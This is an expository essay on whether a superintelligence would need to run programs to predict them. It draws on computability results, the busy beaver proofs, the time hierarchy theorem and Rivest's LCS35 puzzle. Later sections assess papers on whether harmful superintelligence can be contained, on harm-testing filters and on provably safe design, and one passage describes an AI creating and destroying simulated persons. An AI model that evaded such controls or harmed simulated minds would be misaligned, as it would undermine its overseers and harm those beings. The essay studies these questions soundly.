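# Would a superintelligence still need to run programs to find out what they do?

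## The claim that a superintelligence would not need to run programs to understand them

A computer program is a finite list of instructions that a machine carries out step by step on some data, called the program's input. One can find out what a program does by running it on a particular input and observing the result, or by reasoning from its text, much as a mathematician knows that the sum of two even numbers is even without adding any pair. Programmers mostly rely on running the program. Engineers who design chips or aircraft do something similar when they run a program that simulates the chip or aircraft step by step before they build it.

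In 2010, two commenters on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence (AI), disagreed about whether a superintelligence, meaning an agent far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work, would need to run programs to understand them. One of them, rhollerith, wrote that a superintelligence interested in a program or a microprocessor design "will almost certainly not bother actually running the program or simulating the design". He thought it would have much better ways of finding out, however complicated the design and however much it wanted to know. The other, jacob_cannell, answered that no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do on given inputs more simply and quickly than the program itself, so anyone who wants to be certain of the output must, in general, run the program. He appealed to the halting problem (the task of deciding,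 for any program and input, whether the program ever stops) and to the amount of computation required.

rhollerith was not talking about present-day programmers, who in his view do need their tests. He placed the change after an "intelligence explosion", a phrase that comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again. A current definition, by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. Good declined to guess what principles the later machines would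 devise. rhollerith was just as reticent: he expected techniques that involve neither proofs nor runs, and did not care to imagine them. An appeal to unimagined techniques is hard to check, so the case for his claim has to rest on methods that people can already describe and on whatever limits hold for every method.

He expected that after the intelligence explosion, nobody would run a program just to find out what it does, as in a test or a rehearsal. Programs would still run for other purposes, such as keeping a bank's ledgers or playing chess. A superintelligence that worked through a program's instructions one after another in its own thought would also be running the program, and that would count against the claim as much as a run on a separate computer.

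### One input and all inputs

A very small program is enough to show what running a program can and cannot settle. The program takes a whole number *n*, 0 or greater, and prints *n*(*n* + 1) + 41.

What does it print for *n* = 7? This is a single-run question, a question about what a program does on one given input, and one run settles it: 7 × 8 + 41 = 97. (Had the program been one that might never stop, the person waiting for the answer could not be sure of getting it.)

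Whether the program always prints an odd number is an all-inputs question, and so is whether it always prints a prime, a number above 1 that only 1 and itself divide. An all-inputs question asks whether a program has a certain property, meaning some feature of its behaviour, on every possible input. Somebody who runs the program to check for primes will get 41 for *n* = 0, 43 for *n* = 1 and 47 for *n* = 2, and the first forty results are all prime. But *n* = 40 gives 40 × 41 + 41, which is 41 × 41 and so not prime. That run shows that the program doesn't always print a prime, but no number of successful runs could have shown that it does, because there are always more inputs to try.

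Reasoning does better here. Of any two neighbouring whole numbers, one is even, so their product is even, and adding 41 makes it odd. This proves, without running anything, that the result is odd for every *n*. We can also find a result that isn't prime without trying forty values, since for *n* = 41 both terms of the formula are multiples of 41.

Many real programs accept only a finite number of possible inputs, so one could in principle try them all, but this is seldom practical. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible pairs of inputs, and a machine that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 10²² years to get through them.

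A specification, which states precisely what a program or chip should do, consists mostly of all-inputs properties. rhollerith gave examples of these, such as that a bank's program must never allow an unauthorised transaction, must keep a record of every transaction, and must never let money appear or vanish. jacob_cannell was thinking of single-run questions, such as how an aircraft flies at 20,000 feet or what picture a graphics program draws from one particular scene. The two were therefore largely answering different questions. Where the inputs are unlimited, runs alone can't establish that a property holds for all of them, so humans and superintelligences would both need to do some reasoning. For a single-run question, running the program always gives the answer, provided the program stops, and the only dispute is whether another method would take less computation.

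### Three strengths of the claim

The claim that a superintelligence would not need to run programs can mean at least three things:

1. One can learn many useful facts about programs without running them.
2. A designer can learn every fact that matters to the design without running it.
3. Running a program is never the cheapest way to learn anything about it.

The argument about odd numbers shows that some facts about a program can be learned without running it. For the modest version of the claim, it is still an open question how many such facts there are about programs people actually use, and how useful those facts are.

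The version about designers depends on rhollerith's view that anyone with an interest in a program cares only about a small, finite list of its properties, and never about its complete behaviour. This version would be false if a designer could learn even one important fact only by running the program. It could still be true however much effort the reasoning takes, because it concerns only what a designer can learn.

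The extreme version of the claim says that running a program is never the way to learn what it does with the least effort. This version is only about effort, and a single counterexample would refute it. The little program above may be one. Learning what it prints for 7 takes a multiplication and an addition, which is what the program does, and it is hard to think of anything quicker. rhollerith's sentence comes close to this version, since it covers any design and any amount of curiosity and is softened only by "almost certainly". His reasons mostly support the version about designers.

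The three versions of the claim need to be tested separately, because it is easy to take evidence for a weaker version as evidence for a stronger one. A proof that a ledger program never loses money is good evidence for the modest version, but it doesn't show whether a little computation is enough to predict what an aircraft's control program will do in a particular storm.

### Trial runs and the pace of AI progress

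The answer matters partly because Good's argument does not address how the machine would find out whether its new design is any better. AI companies find this out largely by trying designs, and both the building and the trying take time. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, bringing new chip technology into the factories and printing a stock of chips takes many months, and building new chip factories takes years. A designer that thinks faster does not by itself shorten any of these times.

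Chan and colleagues name four frictions that could slow an intelligence explosion: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take a long time. Two of these involve running programs, because research experiments use computing power and the most significant of the slow processes is the training run. If the returns to research effort stay at the levels that historical data suggest and no other bottleneck emerges, they calculate that the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of the full automation of AI research. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. A need for trial runs could well be such a bottleneck.

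If a superintelligence could read a proposed training method and work out how good the resulting model would be, it would not need to run experiments. It would still need the final training run, which produces the model people use, and rhollerith's claim does not cover such runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, only 9.6% of it on the final training of released models. The shares for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax were 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went on experiments at various scales, unreleased models, synthetic training data and other research. The saving could therefore be very large, although some of this computing was done to produce something, such as synthetic data, rather than to learn, and the figures measure money, not the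 amount of computation.

Could more thinking really stand in for experiments? Researchers can already save some by choosing and designing them with more care. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far this goes. They treated research effort *F* as a combination of research computing *K* and intellectual labour *L*:

*F* = [γ*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)*L*^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

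Here γ sets the relative weight of thinking and computing, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is below 1, a fixed amount of computing caps research, however much thinking is done. If σ is above 1, there is no cap, and the formula, taken literally, allows research with no computing at all, which is roughly what rhollerith predicted.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their ratio of computing to staff between 2014 and 2024 as computing became cheaper relative to wages. They got 2.58, well within the range that supports rhollerith's view. Then they redefined *K* as the number of experiments a company could afford at close to the size of its largest models. Such experiments become more expensive as the models grow. With this definition, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is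 impossible in the model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments.

Neither number is very reliable. There were only 27 observations, one per company and year. Whitfill and Wu also lacked data on research computing and assumed it was always a third of training computing, so the number of large experiments hardly varies in their data, which makes its importance hard to estimate. And the figure of 2.58 comes from companies that all ran experiments, so it is a poor guide to a laboratory that ran none. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing mixed. They point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small training runs to larger ones, but this reduces the computing needed and doesn't eliminate the runs.

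### Predicting minds without creating them

The other reason concerns programs that might be minds. In his 2008 essay *Nonperson Predicates*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considered an AI that tries to predict the people around it as accurately as it can. To predict the planets accurately, astronomers ended up with models that follow each planet from moment to moment. Similarly, he argued, the most accurate model of a person may be a simulation so detailed that it is itself a person, though perhaps not the same one. If so, an AI that tested millions or trillions of such models and discarded the ones that predicted badly would create and destroy as many people without any outward sign.

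In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) call the abuse of conscious beings that an AI creates within its own thought "mind crime". They also suggest, very tentatively, that two runs of the same program produce twice as much conscious experience as one, other things being equal. If they are right about this, each further run of a suffering mind adds to the harm, even when the observer learns nothing new from it.

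jacob_cannell expected such runs in enormous numbers. In his 2010 post *Dreams of AIXI* he started from AIXI, a mathematical ideal of intelligence that searches through all the programs that could have produced its observations and gives more weight to the shorter ones. He concluded that simulation is the core of intelligence, and that minds near the ideal will therefore run many simulated worlds with conscious inhabitants, whatever their goals. If rhollerith was right there would be few of these worlds, because nobody would need to run an agent to learn what it will do.

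One commenter on the post rejected its premise, arguing that simulating a consciousness does not create one because experience requires the right sort of physical process. On that view, the number of runs does not matter morally in this way. The same commenter objected that the work in an AIXI-style search grows exponentially with program length, and that the observable universe is too small to complete much of such a search. This objection does not depend on any theory of consciousness, but it applies only to brute-force search, and a superintelligence could still simulate a few people it had particular reason to predict.

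Yudkowsky's own remedy was a test that an AI would apply to its models before running them. The test may fail to clear many harmless models, but it must never clear one that is a person. He admitted that he had only trivial examples of such a test. A commenter on the essay asked whether the AI should discard a model that is definitely a person, or could reason abstractly about what the model would do without running it. Another commenter proposed forbidding the AI only from running such a model, and added that the AI's abstract reasoning would have to pass the test too. That condition is needed because, as Yudkowsky warned in the essay, a part of a model labeled "abstract" is still computation, and the whole model may still be sentient.

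## What undecidability rules out, from 1936 onward

jacob_cannell's first reason for thinking that a superintelligence would have to run programs was the halting problem. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently in 1936 that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case. Their result holds for a superintelligence as much as for anyone else, but whether it favours running programs over reasoning about them is a separate question.

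### A program that contradicts its predictor

The usual modern proof begins by supposing that somebody has written a perfect predictor, *H*. Given the text of any program and any input for it, *H* always finishes, and it correctly prints either "stops" or "runs forever". With *H* in hand, one can build a program that *H* gets wrong:

1. A program's text is data, so one program can take another's text as input, as compilers do every day. A program can even take its own text.
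2. Write a program *D* that takes the text of some program *p* and uses *H* to find out whether *p* would stop if it got its own text as input.
3. If *H* prints "stops", *D* goes into an endless loop. If *H* prints "runs forever", *D* stops.
4. Run *D* on its own text. If *H* prints "stops" for this case, *D* loops forever, and if *H* prints "runs forever", *D* stops. *H* is wrong either way.

So no perfect predictor exists. The argument doesn't depend on how *H* reaches its answers. *H* could run programs, search for proofs, or use one of the techniques rhollerith left unspecified, and it would still fail on *D*.

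More intelligence doesn't help, because a superintelligence running on a computer is itself an algorithm, so its code can take the place of *H*. Unusual hardware wouldn't help either if the Church–Turing thesis is right. This is the widely accepted assumption that a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, can compute anything a step-by-step procedure can.

However, a program that defeats one predictor need not defeat another. Suppose that *H*, given *D*, computes forever without printing anything. Then *D* also runs forever, because it is waiting for *H*, and anyone who can see that *H* is stuck can correctly predict this. No single program defeats every predictor. If one trivial predictor always prints "stops" and another always prints "runs forever", one of them must be right about any particular case, though we may not know which. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences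 to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) states that any algorithm for the halting problem fails on infinitely many cases but may be right about others. There must be infinitely many failures because a programmer could repair a finite number by adding a list of the correct answers.

The theorem also gives no reason to prefer running programs to reasoning about them. If a program stops, a long enough run will show it, but only reasoning can show that a program will never stop. Suppose a program searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and stops if it finds one. A run started in 1950 would still be going, and it would not show whether the next number was a counterexample. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's theorem in the 1990s showed that the search never ends.

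### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a theorem that extends the result to almost every question about what programs compute. It concerns properties that depend only on which output, if any, a program gives for each input. If at least one program has such a property and at least one lacks it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

Call a program a squaring program if it prints *n*² for every whole number *n*, and suppose that a test could always tell whether a program is one. To find out whether a program *a* stops on an input *i*, one could write a new program *t* that takes a number *n*, runs *a* on *i*, throws away the result and then prints *n*². If *a* stops on *i*, then *t* is a squaring program. If *a* doesn't stop, *t* never prints anything. Applying the test to *t* would therefore solve the halting problem, so there can be no such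 test. With small changes, the argument works for any other property of this kind.

The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is shorter than a thousand characters or contains a loop, because one can check these by reading the text. It also doesn't cover behaviour within a fixed number of steps. For example, one can always decide whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that many steps.

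A related result, the Rice–Shapiro theorem, comes closer to supporting jacob_cannell. It concerns methods that can confirm a property for every program that has it, but may never give an answer for programs that lack it. A finite number of outputs is enough to establish any property that such a method can confirm, so one could confirm it just as well by running the program on enough inputs. *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute* (Hoyrup and Rojas, 2014) proves that, for a broad class of outputs, the only usable information a program's text adds to a full description of its output is an upper limit on the length of the shortest program that produces the same output, which anyone can get by measuring the text.

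With a method that has to work for all programs, you can thus learn hardly more by reading a program than by running it. But rhollerith's superintelligence would be interested in particular programs, many of them its own designs, so it wouldn't need a method that works for every program.

### What the theorems leave possible

These theorems don't rule out a correct answer, or a proof, for a particular program. Rice's theorem covers properties such as "always prints an odd number", so no algorithm can recognise that property in every program, but it took only two lines to prove it for the program that prints *n*(*n* + 1) + 41.

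One can also write a sound but incomplete test for halting, which is never wrong when it returns "yes" but may often return "don't know". A very crude one returns "yes" for every program with no loops or recursion, since such a program must reach its end. It returns "don't know" for nearly all interesting programs. A better test can return "yes" for more of them, but there is no best test. Other tests, such as asking a language model whether code will terminate, are occasionally wrong.

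A third way to avoid the problem is to restrict the programming language. If the number of times each loop repeats must be fixed before the loop starts, every program halts. But programmers can then no longer write some programs in the language, such as one that can run any other program in the language. If they could, they could also write one that takes a program's text, runs that program on its own text and adds 1 to the result. Given its own text, this program would have to print a number 1 larger than the number it prints, which is impossible.

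Even in a language where every program halts, questions about what a program does across all inputs can be undecidable. Given any program *a* and input *i*, we can write a program that takes a number *n*, runs *a* on *i* for at most *n* steps, and prints 1 if *a* has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. This new program always halts, and it prints 1 for some *n* exactly when *a* stops on *i*. A general method for telling whether such programs ever print 1 would therefore solve the halting problem.

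### The busy beaver

Very small programs show how far reasoning about particular cases can go. A Turing machine works on an endless tape of cells. At each step it reads one cell and, depending on the symbol there and its current internal state, writes a symbol, moves one cell left or right, and changes state or halts. The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the busy beaver value BB(*n*) in 1962. It is the largest number of steps taken by any machine with *n* states and two symbols that halts when started on a blank tape.

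If we knew BB(*n*), we could find out whether any *n*-state machine halts on a blank tape by running it for BB(*n*) steps, because a machine still running after that will never halt. An algorithm that computed BB(*n*) for every *n* would therefore solve the halting problem for blank tapes. That problem is undecidable, so no such algorithm exists. The theorem doesn't rule out finding individual values, and the first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

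In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Allen Brady, who had settled the maximum for four-state machines, predicted the next year that nobody would ever prove that no five-state machine runs longer before halting. An online collaboration, made up mostly of amateurs, proved it in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof. There are about 16.7 trillion five-state machines, but most duplicate others or differ only in instructions they never reach. Leaving these out reduced the list to 181,385,789, and the proof establishes whether each one halts.

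Running the machines was enough to identify those that halt, all of which do so within 47,176,870 steps, but it could not show that the rest never halt. Before the proof existed, nobody could know whether a machine that had run for 50 million steps, or 50 trillion, was about to halt and set a new record. One machine, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a repeating pattern. Running it that far at a billion steps a second would take more than 10³⁵ years.

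The collaboration therefore wrote "deciders", programs that classify a machine as halting, non-halting or unknown. They leave some machines unknown, but their other classifications are always correct. Most deciders construct a set of configurations (a configuration is the content of the tape together with the machine's position and state) that includes every configuration the machine will reach, and perhaps others. If every configuration in the set leads to another one in the set, and none of them is a halting one, the machine can never halt, so a finite check is enough to prove that it runs forever. None of the deciders could classify thirteen of the machines, which needed individual proofs, one of them almost 7,000 lines long.

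A contributor known as mxdys put all of this into Coq, a program that checks proofs mechanically. Checking takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. According to the July 2026 issue of *TMBR*, the research community's monthly newsletter on BusyBeaverWiki, contributors completed a translation into another proof checker, Lean, that month, most of it with the help of the AI model Claude. Anyone can now find out whether a five-state machine halts by running it for 47,176,870 steps, which takes a computer very little time. This works only because people first proved that this many steps is enough.

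### Six states and beyond

The six-state Busy Beaver value is still unknown. The current record holder, which mxdys found in June 2025, halts after more steps than a tower of powers of ten (10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10, and so on). The height of that tower is a second such tower, whose height is a third, about eight tens high. Even the much smaller record from 2022 has more decimal digits than there are atoms in the universe (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Nobody will ever run the current record machine to its end, yet mxdys proved that it halts and roughly when. This raises the question of when reasoning can give a program's result faster than running it.

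BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* reports 608 undecided six-state machines as of 30 October 2026, not counting equivalent ones. There were 1,094 at the start of July. The September issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) attributes much of that month's progress to the growing use of AI solvers. More intelligence therefore helps to decide individual machines, although it can't provide a method that works for all Turing machines.

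Some of the remaining machines look very hard. The best known, Antihydra, amounts to a few lines of arithmetic. It starts with the number 8 and a counter at 0. If the number is even, it adds 2 to the counter; if the number is odd, it subtracts 1. It then adds half the number, rounded down, to the number and repeats. The number goes through 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and 90, while the counter rises to 6, drops to 5 and rises again. Antihydra halts only if the counter ever reaches −1.

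People have followed this for 2³⁸ rounds, after which the counter stood above 2³⁷. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* lists the problem as unsolved, but puts the chance that the counter will ever fall back to −1 at less than 1 in 10 to the power of 28 billion, assuming that even and odd numbers turn up like heads and tails. This estimate is a way of learning about a program that is neither a proof nor simply a run, which rhollerith expected to exist but did not describe. It is very persuasive, but it depends on the coin-toss assumption, and Blanchard and colleagues warn that bad probabilistic models can predict that a machine will certainly halt when it provably never does.

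AI systems that work on these machines also run them. *At the Limits of Computability* (dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that runs a machine for a fixed number of steps and looks for patterns on the tape. A language model then proposes general rules, tests them with further simulations and drafts a proof, which an agent converts into a form that Lean can check. For eleven six-state machines that nobody had analysed before, the system found and proved exact rules, much like those of Antihydra, that each cover many steps at once. Whether the machines halt remains open. The researchers chose to work from observed behaviour rather than from the machines' instructions, so their results don't show that running the machines is necessary. But the runs supplied the ideas for the proofs, and a superintelligence that never ran anything would have to get such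 ideas another way.

The usual methods of proof can also fail for larger machines. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, constructed a machine with 7,910 states. The standard axioms of set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, are not enough to determine its behaviour. Later machines of this kind search all possible proofs from these axioms and halt if they find a proof that 0 = 1. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the axioms cannot prove their own consistency if they are consistent. They therefore cannot prove that such a machine runs forever, or establish the busy beaver value for its number of states or any larger number.

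BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the smallest known machines whose halting set theory cannot settle. The record fell from 432 states in August 2025 to 215 on 21 October 2026, after a burst of work in which people used ChatGPT and Claude. The first Busy Beaver value that set theory cannot establish therefore lies somewhere between the sixth and the 215th, and Aaronson has conjectured that it comes no later than the 20th. If the axioms are consistent, the 215-state machine never halts, but running it cannot show this. A mathematician can prove it from stronger axioms, but then has to trust those.

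### Whether a program will harm people

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses the halting theorem to argue that nobody can reliably keep a superintelligence from doing harm. The paper describes a hypothetical test, Harm(*R*, *D*), that decides whether a program *R* will harm people when run on input *D*, which may be as complex as the state of the world. A control program could use the test to block harmful runs and allow all others.

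The proof that a harm test is impossible uses a program that takes a Turing machine *T* and an input *I*, runs *T* on *I*, and then harms people. *T* has no contact with the outside world, so the program does harm if and only if *T* halts. A correct harm test would therefore solve the halting problem.

This proves that no test can be right about every program and every input. Yampolskiy, who thinks powerful AI cannot be contained, observed in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs". A superintelligence would be one program, or a few. To close this gap, Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligence can simulate every Turing machine and that its language includes a harmful action. For a suitable *R* of this kind, the harm question is undecidable even when *R* is fixed and only the input varies.

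A system that can simulate any machine need not harm people whenever the simulated machine halts. Given unlimited memory, an ordinary spreadsheet program can simulate any Turing machine, and it then shows numbers on a screen. If a fixed system harms nobody on any input, the question of whether it does harm on a given input is decidable, since the answer is always no. So a fixed system for which the question is undecidable must do harm on at least some inputs. The system that Alfonseca and colleagues describe, for example, does harm when given a machine that halts at once. A designer who wanted a system that never does harm could therefore reject that one without working out what it does on each input. The designer would then need a proof that some other system is harmless. The theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, though it doesn't help in finding one.

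Alfonseca and colleagues also claimed that a harm test would have to simulate the program in isolation. This would strongly support jacob_cannell's side, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. The busy beaver deciders prove that machines never halt without simulating them forever. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues cited about 40 five-state busy beaver candidates whose behaviour nobody had settled, and argued that a superintelligence would be harder to inspect because it has far more states. Three years later, all the five-state machines had proofs. The number of states is also a poor measure of difficulty, since a huge program without loops is certain to halt, while nobody has settled whether Antihydra halts, and it has only six states.

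According to the paper, the best we can hope for in practice is a small but positive error rate. However, a control program that allows only runs approved by a sound but incomplete test never makes the error that matters, which is allowing a harmful run. Its only mistakes are blocking harmless ones. Yudkowsky's proposed test for models that might be people would accept the same trade-off.

More recent work often makes the same step from a result about all programs to a conclusion about one. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* infers from Gödel's and Turing's theorems that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. But a language that can express unpredictable programs can also express perfectly predictable ones, so expressiveness alone can't make a system unpredictable. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial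 General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, is more careful. He argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive AI infallibly, completely and with a manageable amount of computation. A designer may be willing to give up completeness and leave many safe systems uncertified.

### Building only what one can prove

The usual reply to the impossibility results is to build only programs whose behaviour one can prove, instead of testing whatever program comes along. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (*Scientific Reports*). They first show that no verifier can tell, for every AI model, whether all its outputs will meet a given standard. As in the halting proof, they construct a model that runs the verifier on its own code and does the opposite of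 what the verifier predicts. They then note that a designer can start from components with a proven property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. This yields an unlimited number of models proven to have the property, even though no algorithm can pick out all the models that have it.

They add that an AI system should always halt. A standard neural network does, because it performs a fixed number of operations such as addition and multiplication. An agent that calls the network repeatedly may not, so they propose either a counter that forces the system into a final state after a set number of rounds, or a penalty that accumulates until it outweighs any reward for continuing. They claim that once halting is certain, other properties of the system also become decidable.

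This last claim also requires the inputs to have a fixed maximum length. Without that limit, questions about all inputs can be undecidable even for programs that always halt. An input of *L* bits has 2^*L* possible values, and trying them all is as impractical as it was for the program that adds two 64-bit numbers. Melo and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a practical check should take at most about 2⁸⁰ steps, but 2⁸⁰ is only the number of possible ten-character texts at eight bits per character. They mention a method that divides the inputs into regions where the network behaves simply, so that one can check regions instead of single inputs.

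Their more practical suggestion is a filter. The system runs the network, a separate program judges the output, and if the output fails, the system substitutes a harmless standard reply. This guarantees an acceptable output from any network that halts, even if nobody understands it, because nobody has to predict what the network will do. But the guarantee is only as good as the judging program, and they concede that writing one that captures what people want is the main difficulty. For an agent, the program would also have to judge whole sequences of actions, since acceptable outputs can add up to an unacceptable result.

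Real computers have finite memory, and one with *M* bits that receives no further input has at most 2^*M* different states. If it has not halted after 2^*M* steps, it must have been in the same state twice and will repeat itself forever. Strictly speaking, the halting problem is therefore decidable for every computer anyone will ever build. But for one megabit of memory, the number of states has about 300,000 digits, so for real machines jacob_cannell's case has to rest on his other argument, which is about the amount of computation required.

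## When a result can be had faster than by running the program, from 1965 onward

jacob_cannell's other argument was about cost. Suppose that a program certainly stops, so that a run would give the answer. A superintelligence would still have a good reason not to run it if another method took far fewer steps. Such a method is a shortcut. Some programs have one and others provably don't, and for most programs of practical interest nobody knows how large a saving is possible.

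### No shortcut works for every program

In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that a computer can solve more problems if it has more time. Computer scientists now call this the time hierarchy theorem. In its modern form it implies, for example, that a computer can solve some problems in *n*³ steps but not in *n*² steps, where *n* is the length of the input.

The proof adds a time limit to the halting proof. A program accepts an input if it stops and prints "yes". Suppose there is a fast predictor, *F*. Given any program *M*, input *x* and time limit *t*, *F* correctly determines whether *M* accepts *x* within *t* steps, using only half of *t* steps plus a little time to read *M*, *x* and *t*.

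As before, one can write a program *D* that does the opposite of what *F* predicts. *D* takes a program text *p* of length *n*, uses *F* to find out whether *p* accepts its own text within 2^*n* steps, and prints "no" if *F* outputs "yes" and "yes" if *F* outputs "no". *F* is therefore wrong when *D* runs on its own text, provided that *D* finishes within 2^*n* steps. One can ensure this by padding *D* with comments until its text is long enough, because *D* needs only half of the 2^*n* steps to run *F*, plus the reading time.

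No predictor can be right about every program in half the time the program takes to run. Faster hardware would not let a superintelligence get around this limit, because the same hardware would also run the program faster.

As with the halting theorem, the predictor fails on a program built to defeat it, though another predictor may do better on that program. But the hierarchy theorem also shows that some single programs have no substantial shortcut. Let *U* be a program that takes a text *p* of length *n*, runs *p* on its own text for at most 2^*n* steps, and prints "no" if *p* accepted and "yes" otherwise. If another program always gave the same results as *U* in fewer than 2^*n* steps, one could run it on its own text and get the same contradiction. Michael Rabin had already shown in 1960 that some programs are harder still, because every other way of getting their results is slow on all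 but finitely many inputs.

So the extreme version of rhollerith's claim, that running a program is never the fastest way to learn what it does, is false for *U*, although a slightly faster method may exist. This result applies only to methods that must handle all of *U*'s inputs. For any single input, there is a trivial program that prints the right answer, but someone has to find out what to print. *U* also has no practical use, and the theorem provides no way to tell whether a useful program resembles it.

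Memory is easier to save than time. In 2025 Ryan Williams proved that a Turing machine's run of *t* steps can be simulated using only about √(*t* log *t*) cells of memory. A run of a trillion steps could fill a trillion cells, while Williams's method would need about six million, ignoring constant factors. The method recomputes results instead of storing them, so it takes far more than *t* steps. His result also sets a new limit on shortcuts, because it implies that some problems a computer can solve with *s* cells of memory take nearly *s*² steps or more.

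### What the maker of a program may know

A program that starts at 0 and adds 1 a billion times will print 1,000,000,000, as anyone who reads it can see. If it instead adds up the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, the result is *n*(*n* + 1)/2, which takes three operations to compute however large *n* is. Some compilers replace such loops with the formula. The hierarchy theorem allows this, because it rules out only a predictor that saves this much time on every program.

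Repeated squaring is a more revealing example. The program starts with 2 and squares *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder on division by some number *n*. The result is the remainder when 2^(2^*t*) is divided by *n*, written 2^(2^*t*) mod *n*. For *n* = 77 and *t* = 10, the squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16.

Somebody who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can skip nearly all of this work. By Euler's theorem, the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat whenever the exponent grows by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The exponent here is 2¹⁰ = 1024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. In an example this small, one can also notice that the remainders from repeated squaring fall into a cycle of four. When *n* has hundreds of digits, the cycle is normally far too long to find, and the factors are too hard to find for anyone who didn't choose them.

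In 1999 Ronald Rivest, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built a puzzle called LCS35 on repeated squaring. He published a 616-digit number *n*, the product of two secret primes, and set the number of squarings, *t*, to 79,685,186,856,218. The result would unlock a message and a time capsule that MIT otherwise planned to open around 2033. According to SoylentNews, Rivest expected the computation to take 35 years on a single computer, even if its owner replaced the chip every year with the fastest one available. Extra computers would not help, because each squaring depends on the result of the one before.

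Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved the puzzle in 2019 after running a few lines of code on an ordinary PC for three and a half years. At the time, another group was within weeks of finishing a run of about two months on a chip programmed for the task. Both used faster ways of squaring, but neither skipped any of the 80 trillion squarings. Rivest knew the primes, so he could get the same result with about 2,100 squarings, using about 46 to reduce the exponent and about 2,000 to finish.

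Without the primes, a superintelligence would have had to run the program as Fabrot did, unless it could factor *n* or find another shortcut. A large enough quantum computer could factor *n*, and nobody has proved that ordinary computers can't do so quickly or that every shortcut requires the factors. Still, the example suggests that a predictor's knowledge can matter more than its speed. rhollerith's superintelligence would often be predicting programs it had designed, which makes its position more like Rivest's than Fabrot's. But Rivest had a shortcut because he chose a program that has one. The designer of an ordinary program knows why each part is there, but that knowledge may not provide a quick way to get the result.

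### Rule 30 and computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued in 1985 that many systems, in nature as well as in computers, are computationally irreducible, meaning that nobody can predict their later states much faster than by following them step by step. If he is right, jacob_cannell's point holds for many simple and natural programs, not just contrived ones like *U*.

Wolfram's favourite examples are cellular automata, in which every cell in a row is black or white and all cells update at the same time. In the simplest kind, a cell's new colour depends only on its own old colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, and some have obvious shortcuts. Under Rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its neighbours was black. If the first row has a single black cell, one can work out any cell in the trillionth row by comparing the binary digits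 of two numbers.

Under Rule 30, a cell takes its left neighbour's colour if it and its right neighbour were both white, and the opposite of its left neighbour's colour otherwise. A single black cell grows into a triangle that looks random over much of its area. The cells in the middle column start black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and nobody has found a pattern in the column.

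Erica Jen proved in the 1980s that no two neighbouring columns of Rule 30 can both settle into a repeating sequence. Under the rule, two neighbouring columns determine the column to their left, and so every column further left. If both repeated from some row onward, every column to their left would repeat from the same row with the same period. But the triangle widens by one cell per step, so a column far enough to the left stays white for longer than a whole period after that row. Repetition would then keep it white forever, but the edge of the triangle eventually reaches it and turns it black.

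Irreducibility is a conjecture. In 2019 Wolfram offered prizes for answers to three questions about the middle column of rule 30: whether it ever starts to repeat, whether black and white are equally common in the long run, and whether finding its *n*th cell always takes at least about *n* steps. Simulation takes about *n*² steps, because it has to fill in the triangle above the cell. So even if someone proved that *n* steps are necessary, a method much faster than simulation could still exist.

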